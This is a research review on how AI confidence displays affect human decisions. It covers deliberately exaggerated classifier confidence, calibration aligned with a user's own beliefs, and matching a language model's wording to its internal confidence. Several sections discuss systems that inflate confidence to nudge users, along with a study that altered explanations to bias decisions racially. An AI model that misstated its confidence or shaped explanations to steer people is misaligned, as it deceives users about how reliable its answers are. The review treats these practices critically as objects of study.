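People tend to give advice less weight than it deserves, so a system that shows its true confidence may have too little influence, and exaggerating that confidence could lead to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* and found that exaggeration made people's final answers more accurate. Their result is the best experimental argument against showing calibrated confidence. But the advice in the study was better than the participants' own judgement in all four tasks, and much better in two, so almost anything that made people follow it more could have helped.

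### The underweighting of advice

Psychologists usually measure the weight of advice with numerical estimates. If someone guesses 100, hears an advisor say 200 and settles on 130, they have moved 30% of the way, so the weight is 0.3. When the person and the advisor are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the best weight is 0.5, and it is higher if the advisor is more accurate. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2023), which covers 129 datasets and 17,296 people, found average weights of 0.32 for advisors described as low in quality, 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.48 for those described as high in quality.

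*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average.

The size of the shortfall is less certain. In a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated the weight participants gave to a personal AI system's advice at 0.55 by one method and 0.41 by another. Discounting advice may also be a sensible habit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that people carry the habit into the laboratory from everyday life, where trusting too easily can do them a lot of harm.

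### How an inflated number can correct the final judgement

Suppose a user is 65% sure that a painting is Baroque, and a calibrated system gives "Renaissance" a confidence of 70%. If these are the only two options, equally likely beforehand, and the user and the system rely on independent evidence, the user should combine the two by subtracting log odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c} - \log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

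Here $c$ is the displayed confidence, $u$ is the user's confidence in the other answer, and $p$ is the resulting probability that the system is right. The weight $w$ should be 1. The log odds are 0.85 for the system and 0.62 for the user, so the user should end up 56% sure of "Renaissance" and switch.

A user who gives the system's advice half the weight it deserves ends up 45% confident in the system's answer and keeps their own, which is wrong more often than not. Doubling the system's log odds, which is temperature scaling with $T = 0.5$, raises its stated confidence from 70% to 84%. The user still halves the log odds, but this now gives the correct value, so they end up 56% confident in the system's answer.

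| Displayed confidence | Weight on advice | Result if the user is 65% sure of the other answer | Result if the user is 80% sure of the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (true) | Half | 45% | 28% |
| 84% (inflated) | Half | 56% | 37% |
| 70% (true) | Full | 56% | 37% |
| 84% (inflated) | Full | 75% | 58% |

In the last row, a user who already weighs advice properly is 80% sure of their own answer. They should keep it, but they switch because of the classifier's inflated confidence.

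### The behaviour model and the fitted exaggeration

Vodrahalli and colleagues first collected data from 246 people. Each answered 32 two-choice questions about one of four things: the period of a painting, the US city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether a person's income was high or low. They answered on a slider running from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, saw the advice marked on the same slider, and could then change their answer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people.

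Participants changed their answer only about half of the time, so the researchers modelled their behaviour in two stages. One small neural network predicts whether a person will change their answer, and another predicts how far they will move it if they do. Both use the person's initial confidence, the confidence of the advice, whether the person and the advice agree, and personal details such as age and education. On test data, the first network distinguished changed from unchanged answers fairly well (AUC above 0.81), and the second explained 73% of the variation in how far people moved.

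The researchers then looked for a better number to display. With $A$ as the log odds of the original advice, they used

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathrm{sign}(A)\,(\alpha |A| + \beta)}}, \qquad \alpha, \beta \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ stretches the confidence, and $\beta$ sets a minimum. At $\beta = 1$, the display never shows less than 73%. The sign term keeps the recommended answer the same, so the system's accuracy can't change. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were chosen by feeding the altered advice into the behaviour model and minimising the cross-entropy of the predicted final answers. Nizri and colleagues' prospect-theory correction also exaggerates confidence, but it relies on a general theory of how people weigh probabilities, whereas this function comes from data on how people used advice.

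The fitted $\beta$ was large, so even advice that was barely better than a coin toss appeared fairly confident. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2022), gives the example of a stated confidence of 70% that became 80%. In the formula above, that change would exactly correct for someone who gives advice 61% of the weight it deserves.

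### Results in simulation and with people

| Test | Accuracy of the advice | Gain in final accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 75% | 0.7 |
| Simulation | 79% | 1.9 |
| Simulation | 85% | 3.1 |
| UK participants, paintings | 90% | 8.5 |
| UK participants, cities | 87% | 1.7 |
| UK participants, both tasks | 89% | 5.2 |

The simulated gains are weak evidence because they come from the same behaviour model that the researchers used to choose the exaggeration. They mainly show that the optimisation worked. The case for exaggeration depends on the experiments with new participants. The researchers recruited 50 people per task, for the four tasks in the US and two tasks in the UK, and randomly assigned each person to the original or the exaggerated display.

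Showing exaggerated confidence raised accuracy in nearly all of the US tasks. The gain was statistically significant when the US and UK results were pooled (p = 0.009). The size of the gain is less certain because each UK group had only about 25 people per task.

Exaggeration also increased participants' confidence in the right answer, with much stronger statistical support. But that measure counts confidence in right answers as positive and in wrong ones as negative, so a higher score doesn't show that participants' confidence was justified, because anyone who is right more often than not can raise their score by claiming to be surer.

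### A push towards better advice

The next table compares the advice with the people who received it. The last column gives the share of disagreements in which the advice would be right if its errors were unrelated to theirs.

| Task | People alone | Advice | Advice right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 84% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 74% |
| Income | 70.1% | 78.1% | 60% |
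| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 57% |

When people give in to the advice about paintings, they correct about five wrong answers for every right answer they spoil. For sarcasm, the two numbers are nearly equal. Vodrahalli and colleagues found larger gains for paintings and cities, and they list as a limitation that the advice was better than people's own answers.

A further test on 100 people suggests that the confidence scores themselves mattered little. For paintings, the researchers replaced every score with the same number, either 75% or about 98%, so people could no longer tell from the scores which advice was more reliable.

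| Display | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Fitted exaggeration | 69.9% | 82.7% |
| Always 75% | 63.2% | 79.8% |
| Always about 98% | 70.3% | 81.5% |

Groups of 23 to 28 people are too small to rank these displays. Vodrahalli and colleagues also compared people who started from similar answers, giving rare starting answers as much weight as common ones. In that analysis, the original display raised accuracy by 19.0 points and the other three raised it by 26.5 to 29.1 points. In both analyses, a constant number did about as well as the fitted function. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 90% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

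*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports the opposite result in the photograph experiments described earlier, where the overconfident system helped people less than the calibrated one did. The system was only slightly more accurate than the people, so they had little to gain from following it more often.

The original advice may also have been less calibrated than it seemed. Its ECE was 0.074 for all four tasks together. But it was right much more often on paintings than on sarcasm, while its average position on the slider (with wrong advice counted as negative) was similar in every task. Calibrated advice would have been more confident about paintings, so the original advice was probably underconfident in that task, which had the largest reported gain. Averages of many people's answers are often underconfident, and some of the "exaggeration"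 may have corrected this.

### Confidently wrong advice

Showing exaggerated confidence also makes wrong advice look more reliable. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), participants were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was overconfident than when its confidence was calibrated. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that people rarely reached the right decision when their own confidence and the system's were both misplaced. Vodrahalli and colleagues' behaviour model predicts that people will change their answers most often after confident wrong advice, because most people start out right and such advice contradicts them.

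All of these mistakes count equally toward average accuracy. Given the 84% figure for paintings, exaggeration does more harm than good once a mistake it causes is more than about five times as harmful as one it prevents. The real limit is probably lower, because exaggeration changes the displayed confidence most when the true confidence is low. The method can account for differences in harm by using a different loss function, but Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test one.

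### Feedback, repeated use and stakes

Participants in these experiments never learned which answers were right. Li and Steyvers showed that people given feedback can learn to discount an overconfident system, and the exaggeration would then lose its effect. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that participants bet less after a few confidently wrong answers. They see no contradiction with the earlier result, because Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't study how people adapt over time. That seems right, since an exaggerated number might help at first but do harm later.

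Showing users the system's results may also reduce underweighting, without exaggerating the system's confidence. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust in an accurate system generally grew as people saw its results. But trust dropped after cases where the system did worse than the user, and users' next predictions also got worse. Making wrong advice more persuasive would presumably make such setbacks more common.

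The experiments also do not show what happens when people can lose something by following wrong advice. The published bonus formula scores only the first answer, which people gave before they saw the advice, so they apparently lost nothing by accepting a wrong recommendation. Dhuliawala and colleagues considered it inadequate to ask paid online participants how confident they were, so they had people bet money.

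### Users who need a lower number

Under the same theory, showing too little confidence is sometimes best. Vodrahalli and colleagues worked out the best display for an imaginary user whose behaviour the system knows exactly. If the user follows advice only when the confidence shown is at least ten points above their own, the display should exaggerate just enough to reach that margin. The display may need to understate the system's confidence for a user who overvalues advice. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes them as finding a benefit from skewing confidence in either direction, but their experiments tested only exaggeration.

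They fitted one function for everyone. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) stresses that people differ in how readily they accept advice, and that the same person may vary from case to case. Exaggerating confidence by the same amount for everyone will therefore lead some users to accept advice too readily.

Learners may also benefit from an underconfident system. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed immature cells, a possible sign of cancer. They practised with a classifier that was right 94% of the time, then worked without it. During practice, one group saw the classifier's original, underconfident probabilities, another saw recalibrated ones, and a third saw only its predicted classes. Recalibration changed only how extreme the probabilities were, so it didn't affect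 the classifier's accuracy.

Only the first group became better calibrated. Its calibration error (a squared difference) fell from 0.063 to 0.041. These participants' ability to tell the cells apart improved no more than in the other groups, so they had learned to give less extreme answers in general rather than to recognise which cells were hard. The experiment didn't measure decisions made with the classifier's help, so it doesn't contradict Vodrahalli and colleagues. But a display that makes people follow good advice could later leave them more overconfident when they work alone.

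### Whether exaggeration deceives users

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their system can mislead people and write that the method is not currently suitable for practical use. They also defend the idea as a nudge that helps people absorb what a probability means. On this view, if a user treats a displayed 80% as 70%, displaying 80% correctly conveys a probability of 70%. This only works for users who misread the number by the expected amount. Anyone who takes it literally ends up with a false belief, and the developer knows that some users will.

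James Zou, the senior researcher, told Stanford HAI that an overconfident system could lead people to make mistakes, but that such errors are inevitable because a fallible human makes the final decision. His response addresses the complaint that exaggeration causes errors, but not the objection that people would base their decisions on a number the developer has deliberately distorted.

Users are also unlikely to notice without feedback, and Jones and colleagues suspect that much everyday use of AI offers none. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show how the same approach can serve opposite purposes. They trained behaviour models on the decisions of 272 people and used them to alter the explanations shown with a system's recommendations, but not the recommendations themselves.

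When explanations were altered to improve people's decisions, accuracy rose in three of four tasks. When they were altered to bias decisions, for example towards predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not, people's decisions became significantly less fair in three of the four. In both cases, participants rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than ordinary ones.

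Telling users that the displayed confidence is too high would answer the objection but might remove the benefit, since participants in the second photograph experiment overcorrected once they knew that the system was overconfident. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* rejects secretly misreporting confidence, even for teaching. It proposes keeping the calibrated probability available and labelling any altered number as a teaching aid.

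Developers can also respond to underweighting without exaggerating the system's confidence. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI predictions can be corrected, it is usually better to assign each case to either the radiologist or the AI system. A simpler option is to tell people how accurate the advice is. Vodrahalli and colleagues apparently told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but for paintings it was right 90% of the time. The true figure might have persuaded people to rely on it more.

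## Fitting the system's confidence to what the user already believes

A calibrated confidence is correct on average, but a user who already has an opinion needs to know how often the system is right when they hold that opinion. Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argued that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can therefore keep a sensible user from making the best decisions. When they tested this with a card game, recalibrating a system's confidence against the players' own improved the players' guesses by about two percentage points.

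### A calibrated number that misleads

Suppose a doctor and a classifier both review 1,000 scans and give each one either a 30% or a 60% probability of containing a tumour. Each misses some tumours that the other finds, and both mistake a harmless kind of scar for a tumour. The table shows how many scans contain a tumour.

| | Classifier gives 30% | Classifier gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gives 30% | 20 of 400 (5%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
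| Doctor gives 60% | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated. It gives 600 scans a 30% chance of containing a tumour, and 180 of them do. It gives 400 scans a 60% chance, and 240 of them do. The doctor is also perfectly calibrated, with the same figures. With a threshold of 50%, either of them alone would classify 660 scans correctly.

The best rule is to diagnose a tumour when exactly one of the two probabilities, the doctor's or the classifier's, is 60%, which is right for 820 scans. But a doctor who already leans towards a tumour would then have to drop the diagnosis because the classifier's probability rose from 30% to 60%. Hardly anyone would read a probability that way. Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez assume a rational user, who is never less inclined to give the positive answer because a probability is higher, whether it is the classifier's or their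 own. Such a user's best rule is to diagnose a tumour when at least one of the probabilities is 60%, which is right for 780 scans.

Ordinary recalibration can't recover the other 40 scans, because the classifier's numbers already match the observed frequencies and isotonic regression would leave them unchanged. The 40 scans are part of the grouping loss, which the doctor's opinion could help to reduce.

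### Alignment

Let $A$ be the system's confidence and $H$ the user's, both for the same outcome $Y = 1$, such as "tumour". The two are perfectly aligned if

$$\mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid H = h, A = a) \le \mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid H = h', A = a') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } a \le a'.$$

In other words, if neither number falls, the outcome must not become less likely. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule:

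$$\mathrm{MAE} = \max_{h \le h',\, a \le a'} \bigl[\mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid h, a) - \mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid h', a')\bigr]$$

The expected alignment error (EAE) averages the violations over all $N$ such pairs of combinations, counting pairs in the right order as zero:

$$\mathrm{EAE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{h \le h',\, a \le a'} \bigl[\mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid h, a) - \mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid h', a')\bigr]_+$$

In the tumour example, when one number rises from 30% to 60% and the other stays at 60%, the chance of a tumour falls from 80% to 40%, so the maximum error is 0.40. Two of the nine pairs (each combination also pairs with itself) have a violation of this size, so the expected error is 0.8/9, or about 0.09.

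Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez proved that a rational user's loss can't exceed a fixed multiple of the maximum alignment error. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) gives the multiple as 2.5 if a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In the tumour example, this bound allows a loss of up to 100 percentage points, but the actual loss is four. The loss is therefore sure to be small when the maximum alignment error is small, but it can also be small when the error is large.

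Alignment depends only on the order of the system's confidence values, so an overconfident system can still be perfectly aligned. With two classes, temperature scaling keeps that order, so it can't change the alignment error.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured how misaligned systems were with their users in the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. The maximum error was 0.07 for cities, 0.11 for paintings and 0.13 for sarcasm, but 0.67 for income. Because the maximum error is the largest of many differences, chance alone will raise it in a finite sample. But the income task also had by far the highest expected error, so a single odd combination probably doesn't explain the result.

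### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a system's probabilities to be calibrated within each of several groups of cases, as well as overall. Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez group cases by the user's confidence and show that multicalibration over these groups is enough for alignment. If the displayed number equals the true frequency at every level of the user's confidence, a higher number always means a more likely outcome.

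In the tumour example, the system would first ask for the doctor's estimate. If the doctor gave 30%, it would replace the classifier's 30% and 60% with 5% and 80%. If the doctor gave 60%, it would replace them with 80% and 40%. A doctor who diagnosed a tumour whenever the displayed number was above 50% would then diagnose 820 scans correctly.

The system's number now already takes the doctor's opinion into account, so the same scan can produce different numbers for different doctors. A doctor who started at 60% and sees 40% should adopt the 40%. A doctor who treats it as a second opinion and averages the two ends up at 50%, which counts their own opinion twice.

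### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, designed a game in which they could control alignment. Each of its 24 rounds has a pile of 65 red and black cards, and the game picks one at random. The player sees 21 cards from the pile, states how likely the picked card is to be red and guesses its colour. The player then sees an AI system's probability of red and can revise both answers. Players gained a point for a right final guess, lost one for a wrong guess, and received £0.12 per point at the end.

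The researchers scripted the system to be calibrated. It gave one of 12 probabilities, from 1/13 to 12/13. Each probability was paired with two piles, one with more red cards than the probability implied and one with fewer by the same amount. For example, 46% might be paired with a pile containing 35 red cards (54%) and another containing 25 (38%). Every player got both piles, so the probability was right on average. The researchers told players that the system saw all the cards but might make unknown errors.

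The first three groups, of about 100 players each, had the same piles and the same system, and differed only in how the visible cards were chosen. In the least aligned group, black cards had four times the odds of appearing if the pile was redder than the system's number, and red cards did if it was less red. In the example, players would see about 6 red cards out of 21 from the pile with 35 red cards, and about 14 from the pile with 25. So when the system gave 46%, the players who were surer of red had the pile with fewer red cards. The second group had the opposite bias, and the third had none.

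The fourth group had the same piles and visible cards as the least aligned group, but with recalibrated numbers. To fit the correction, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez had 302 other people play the game and, after exclusions, used 24 rounds from each of 260 players. They sorted the rounds into four bands by the player's initial confidence and applied histogram binning separately in each band, with five bins holding equal numbers of rounds, about 300 each. The system then showed the average share of red cards in the matching bin.

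This is an unusually good calibration set. The researchers also averaged the true share of red cards in each pile instead of the colours of the picked cards, which gives more precise estimates. A hospital couldn't do this, because it sees only whether each patient has the disease, not the true probability of disease.

| Visible cards | Maximum alignment error | Expected alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
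| Biased away from the system's number | 0.10 | 0.00065 | 0.090 |
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.00030 | 0.055 |
| Biased towards the system's number | 0.20 | 0.00693 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards it, numbers recalibrated | 0.12 | 0.00236 | 0.033 |

Recalibration lowered the maximum alignment error by 40%. It also lowered the expected alignment error by 66%, to about a third of its original value, according to the paper's figures, although the text gives the reduction as a third. The expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also note. Among the first three groups, the least aligned had the lowest measured ECE, so better calibration can't explain why the other two did better.

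### Results

The best guess is the more common colour in the pile, even if the picked card turns out to be the other colour. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured how often players' final guesses matched the best guess, separately for rounds in which the first guess was wrong and rounds in which it was right. The table gives the differences from the least aligned group.

| Group | Rounds that began wrong | Rounds that began right |
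|---|---|---|
| The two better-aligned groups | +0.15 or more | −0.01 and −0.02 |
| Recalibrated numbers | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The evidence for the first gain of at least 0.15 is very strong, with odds of more than 100 to 1 that alignment helped. The odds that recalibration helped are also above 100 to 1 in rounds that began right, but only 2.59 to 1 in rounds that began wrong, or a probability of about 72% that the rate rose at all.

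The large difference is weaker evidence about alignment than it seems, because players in different groups made their initial wrong guesses in different kinds of rounds. In the least aligned group, a typical error involves the pile with 35 red cards. The player sees mostly black cards and guesses black, and the system's 46% also favours black, so it can't help the player correct the guess. In the group with the opposite bias, a typical error might involve a pile with 20 red cards, for which the system gives 23%. The player sees about 12 red cards out of 21 and guesses red, but the 23% is a strong hint that black is the better guess.

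Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez separated the rounds by first guess to allow for the different numbers of misleading piles. This doesn't make the system's advice equally useful in the rounds they compared, but they also calculated how accurate a rational user could be in each group and found barely noticeable differences. So the limit in their theory can't explain a gap of 0.15.

### What the recalibration changed

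The comparison between the last two groups is cleaner because they had the same piles and the same visible cards. The experiment is also one of the few in which a real recalibration algorithm, not a script, changed the numbers people saw. Unlike the isotonic regression that Nizri and colleagues used, this algorithm had little average error to remove and mainly corrected how the number related to the player's own belief.

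The gain was small, at two more best guesses per 100 rounds, or about one extra for every two players. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect with finer bins or more calibration data. The players may also have misread the new numbers. For example, a player might see 6 red cards out of 21 and think red has a 27% chance. If the correction changes the system's 46% to 54%, red is now the better guess, but a player who treats the 54% as a second opinion will average it with their own 27% and still choose black. Nobody told the players that the system's number already took their own answer into account. Telling them might increase the benefit more than finer bins would.

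Some of the gain may come from better predictions rather than better confidence. A correction that moves the system's confidence in a colour from 46% to 54% also changes which colour it favours. In the recalibrated group, the system disagreed with players' first guesses slightly more often, which fits this explanation. To separate the two effects, the experiment would need a version of the correction that never moves the confidence across 50%.

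The researchers also excluded players who gave unusual answers in simple test rounds. They removed 17 of the 102 players in the least aligned group and 9 of the 100 in the recalibrated group. The test rounds were the same for everyone, so this imbalance may be due to chance, but it could matter when the difference is as small as 0.02.

The card game is also artificial, and the researchers created the misalignment on purpose. When they left the visible cards unbiased, the maximum alignment error was only 0.06, so recalibration would have had little to correct. A real application would need labelled cases for which users had also stated their confidence, and people may state it less carefully at work than in a game where they have to do so every round.

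The main results are about the quality of players' decisions, not their trust. At the end, players rated their agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust the estimates of the AI", but Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez published only a chart of the averages, with no test of the differences. So the experiment does not establish whether people trust a system more when its numbers fit their own judgement.

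### Learning to use aligned numbers

Alignment may matter more to people who use a system for a long time. If alignment is perfect, a user at any given level of confidence does best by choosing the positive answer when the system's number exceeds some cut-off. A card player with four levels of confidence would have to learn only four cut-offs, whereas without alignment they might have to learn a separate decision for each of the 48 combinations of their confidence and the system's number.

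Corvelo Benz and colleagues express this advantage as regret, the total extra loss over $T$ decisions compared with always following the best rule. Let $|H|$ and $|A|$ be the numbers of different confidence values that the user and the system give. Without alignment, every learning method has some problem on which its regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{|H|\,|A|\,T}$. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{|H|\,T \log T}$, however many confidence values the system gives. This assumes that the user always learns the true outcome, whatever they decide, which isn't the case for a bank that rejects a loan and never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it.

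They tested the idea with simulated learners on data from the card game and from Vodrahalli and colleagues' four tasks. Methods that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, except on the badly misaligned income task. The cut-off methods also found the best rule in the least aligned card group. These methods only require that, for a given level of the player's confidence, a higher number from the system usually means more red cards, and this was still true in that group.

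The learners were algorithms, and people may learn much more slowly, as Stanciu and Fiser's results suggest. The theory also assumes that alignment stays the same. If the displayed number depends on the confidence users report, they may report it differently once they notice this, and the correction would then need new data.

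## Matching a language model's wording to its confidence

Language models usually answer questions in sentences, without the percentage a classifier would show, so readers have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. A developer who wants to correct that judgement has to correct the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that readers judged a model's answers better when its wording matched its internal confidence, though the readers' own answers didn't become more accurate. The researchers simulated the matched wording from people's ratings, so nobody in the study used a system that worked this way.

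### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 336 trivia questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, which made them harder than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of its questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample.

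For a multiple-choice question, a model's internal confidence was the probability it gave the letter it chose, relative to the other three letters. For a trivia question, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave "true" as its confidence.

In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers and ordinary explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal confidence. The calibration gap is the difference between the ECE of the readers' estimates and that of the internal confidence. The discrimination gap is the same comparison for AUC. The table also includes the second experiment's results for matched wording.

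| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

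With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence was a fairly good guide to which were right. The calibration gap was large for the exam questions, where readers overestimated the models' accuracy, but only 0.024 for trivia.

### Stated certainty and length

In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. Each level of confidence had a long version, a short version and one that was just a phrase, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. The researchers spread all nine versions evenly over the questions, so the wording did not depend on the model's internal confidence.

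For all three models, readers' estimates rose with every step in stated certainty. They also rose with the length of the explanation, but readers of long explanations were no better at spotting wrong answers. Their average AUC was 0.54, compared with 0.57 for readers who saw only the phrase. A developer who makes a model's answers longer may therefore make them more convincing without making them easier to judge.

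### Simulating matched wording

To simulate matching, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they matched "not sure" to confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" to confidence between 65% and 75%, and "sure" to anything higher.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed about 71% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, readers' estimates ended up better calibrated than the model's internal confidence, which was too low. The discrimination gap shrank by 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini.

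These figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, which amounts to a little over half of the reported improvement. That average includes some poor cut-offs, so cut-offs chosen on separate data would probably give an improvement between the two.

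Length could also have contributed to the gain, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Two thirds of the explanations in the second experiment were short or only a phrase, and shorter text lowers readers' estimates, which by itself reduces overconfidence. In a third experiment, with 81 people, the researchers didn't vary the length. The two exam models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, and the ECE after matching was 0.158 for GPT-3.5 and 0.195 for PaLM 2.

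People who worked on the exam questions also gave their own answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time and were about as accurate as the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the model's wording to its confidence didn't improve their accuracy. As in Zhang and colleagues' income task, people gained little from knowing that an answer was doubtful because they had no better one.

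### How this differs from recalibrating a number

Matching a model's wording to its confidence can improve readers' discrimination, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling with two classes can't do this. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers right and sounds equally sure of all of them. A reader who knows nothing about the subject can't tell which are right, so the reader's AUC is 0.5. If the model instead writes "I am sure" for 35 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, and "I am not sure" for the rest, a reader who goes by the phrase alone has an AUC of 0.70. The model's internal confidence hasn't improved, but the reader can now see some of it. The gain is therefore closer to that from showing a hidden confidence score than to that from correcting a wrong one.

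Calibration then depends on what readers take the phrases to mean. In the example, answers with "I am sure" are right 70% of the time, and the other answers 30%. If readers take the phrases to mean 85% and 45%, the ECE is 0.15. The developer can reduce this error only by choosing another phrase or moving the cut-off, because a phrase isn't a number that can be lowered by 15 points.

Changing a model's confidence phrase also tends to change the rest of its explanation. A display can replace 90% with 70% and leave everything else alone, but a model that has to explain why it is "not sure" will write different reasons, which may themselves persuade readers that the answer is wrong. The answer could change too. In one published example, about two colliding carts, the short "not sure" explanation starts with the right answer, A, then includes an objection to it and ends with D as the correct answer.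 The phrase-only versions avoid this problem, but the results for matched wording combine all three lengths.

### Hedges in the wrong places

A model's ordinary wording still seems to be a poor guide to its internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found only a weak relation between the two at the level of individual answers, across 30 models and 10 tasks. Asking for a number may not help. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it gave a numerical rating. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) proposes rewriting a model's responses so that their wording is calibrated.

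However good the rewriting is, it can only pass on what the confidence signal contains. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks one and places it. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked whether they would accept each placement. One group could see the board. The other four saw only the model's message, in one of these versions:

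| Message | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| Piece described precisely | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges wherever the model's stated uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

Hedges helped people reject wrong placements when the researchers used the right answers to decide where to put them. When the researchers used the model's own uncertainty instead, acceptance of right placements fell by about 19 points and acceptance of wrong ones by only 7, compared with the description alone. The model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.5 on these placements, so the hedges appeared almost at random. People still took the hedges into account, and were worse at telling right placements from wrong ones than people who had seen no hedges.

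Recalibration wouldn't solve this. Over a larger set of placements, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the model's raw probabilities from 0.44 to 0.16, but their AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.62. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates the effect of weak discrimination with a model that withholds its doubtful answers. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model would have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

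### Confidence scores in a trivia tournament

In the studies above, people judged single answers that had no consequences for them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 23 experienced quiz players who competed in nine teams over 24 games and chose their AI teammates from 16 systems.

On some questions, any person or AI system could buzz in with an answer, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute an AI system to stop it from buzzing, so they decided whether to delegate to it before they knew its answer. A system's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of this decision. One system was muted right after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have without muting, though they usually muted a system later than would have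 been best.

On other questions, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with a confidence score and an explanation for each, and then settled on a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final ones 82%. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59% of the time.

Confidence only weakly predicted whether a team would switch. One of the researchers used video recordings to note what the teams seemed to base their decisions on. In 682 revisions, the team had a real choice and a right answer was available, and 55% of these followed an answer that both AI systems had given. In the other 307, teams relied on their own knowledge 75% of the time and on an explanation 10% of the time. They relied on a confidence score less than 4% of the time (about 11 decisions), and about six of those decisions were right.

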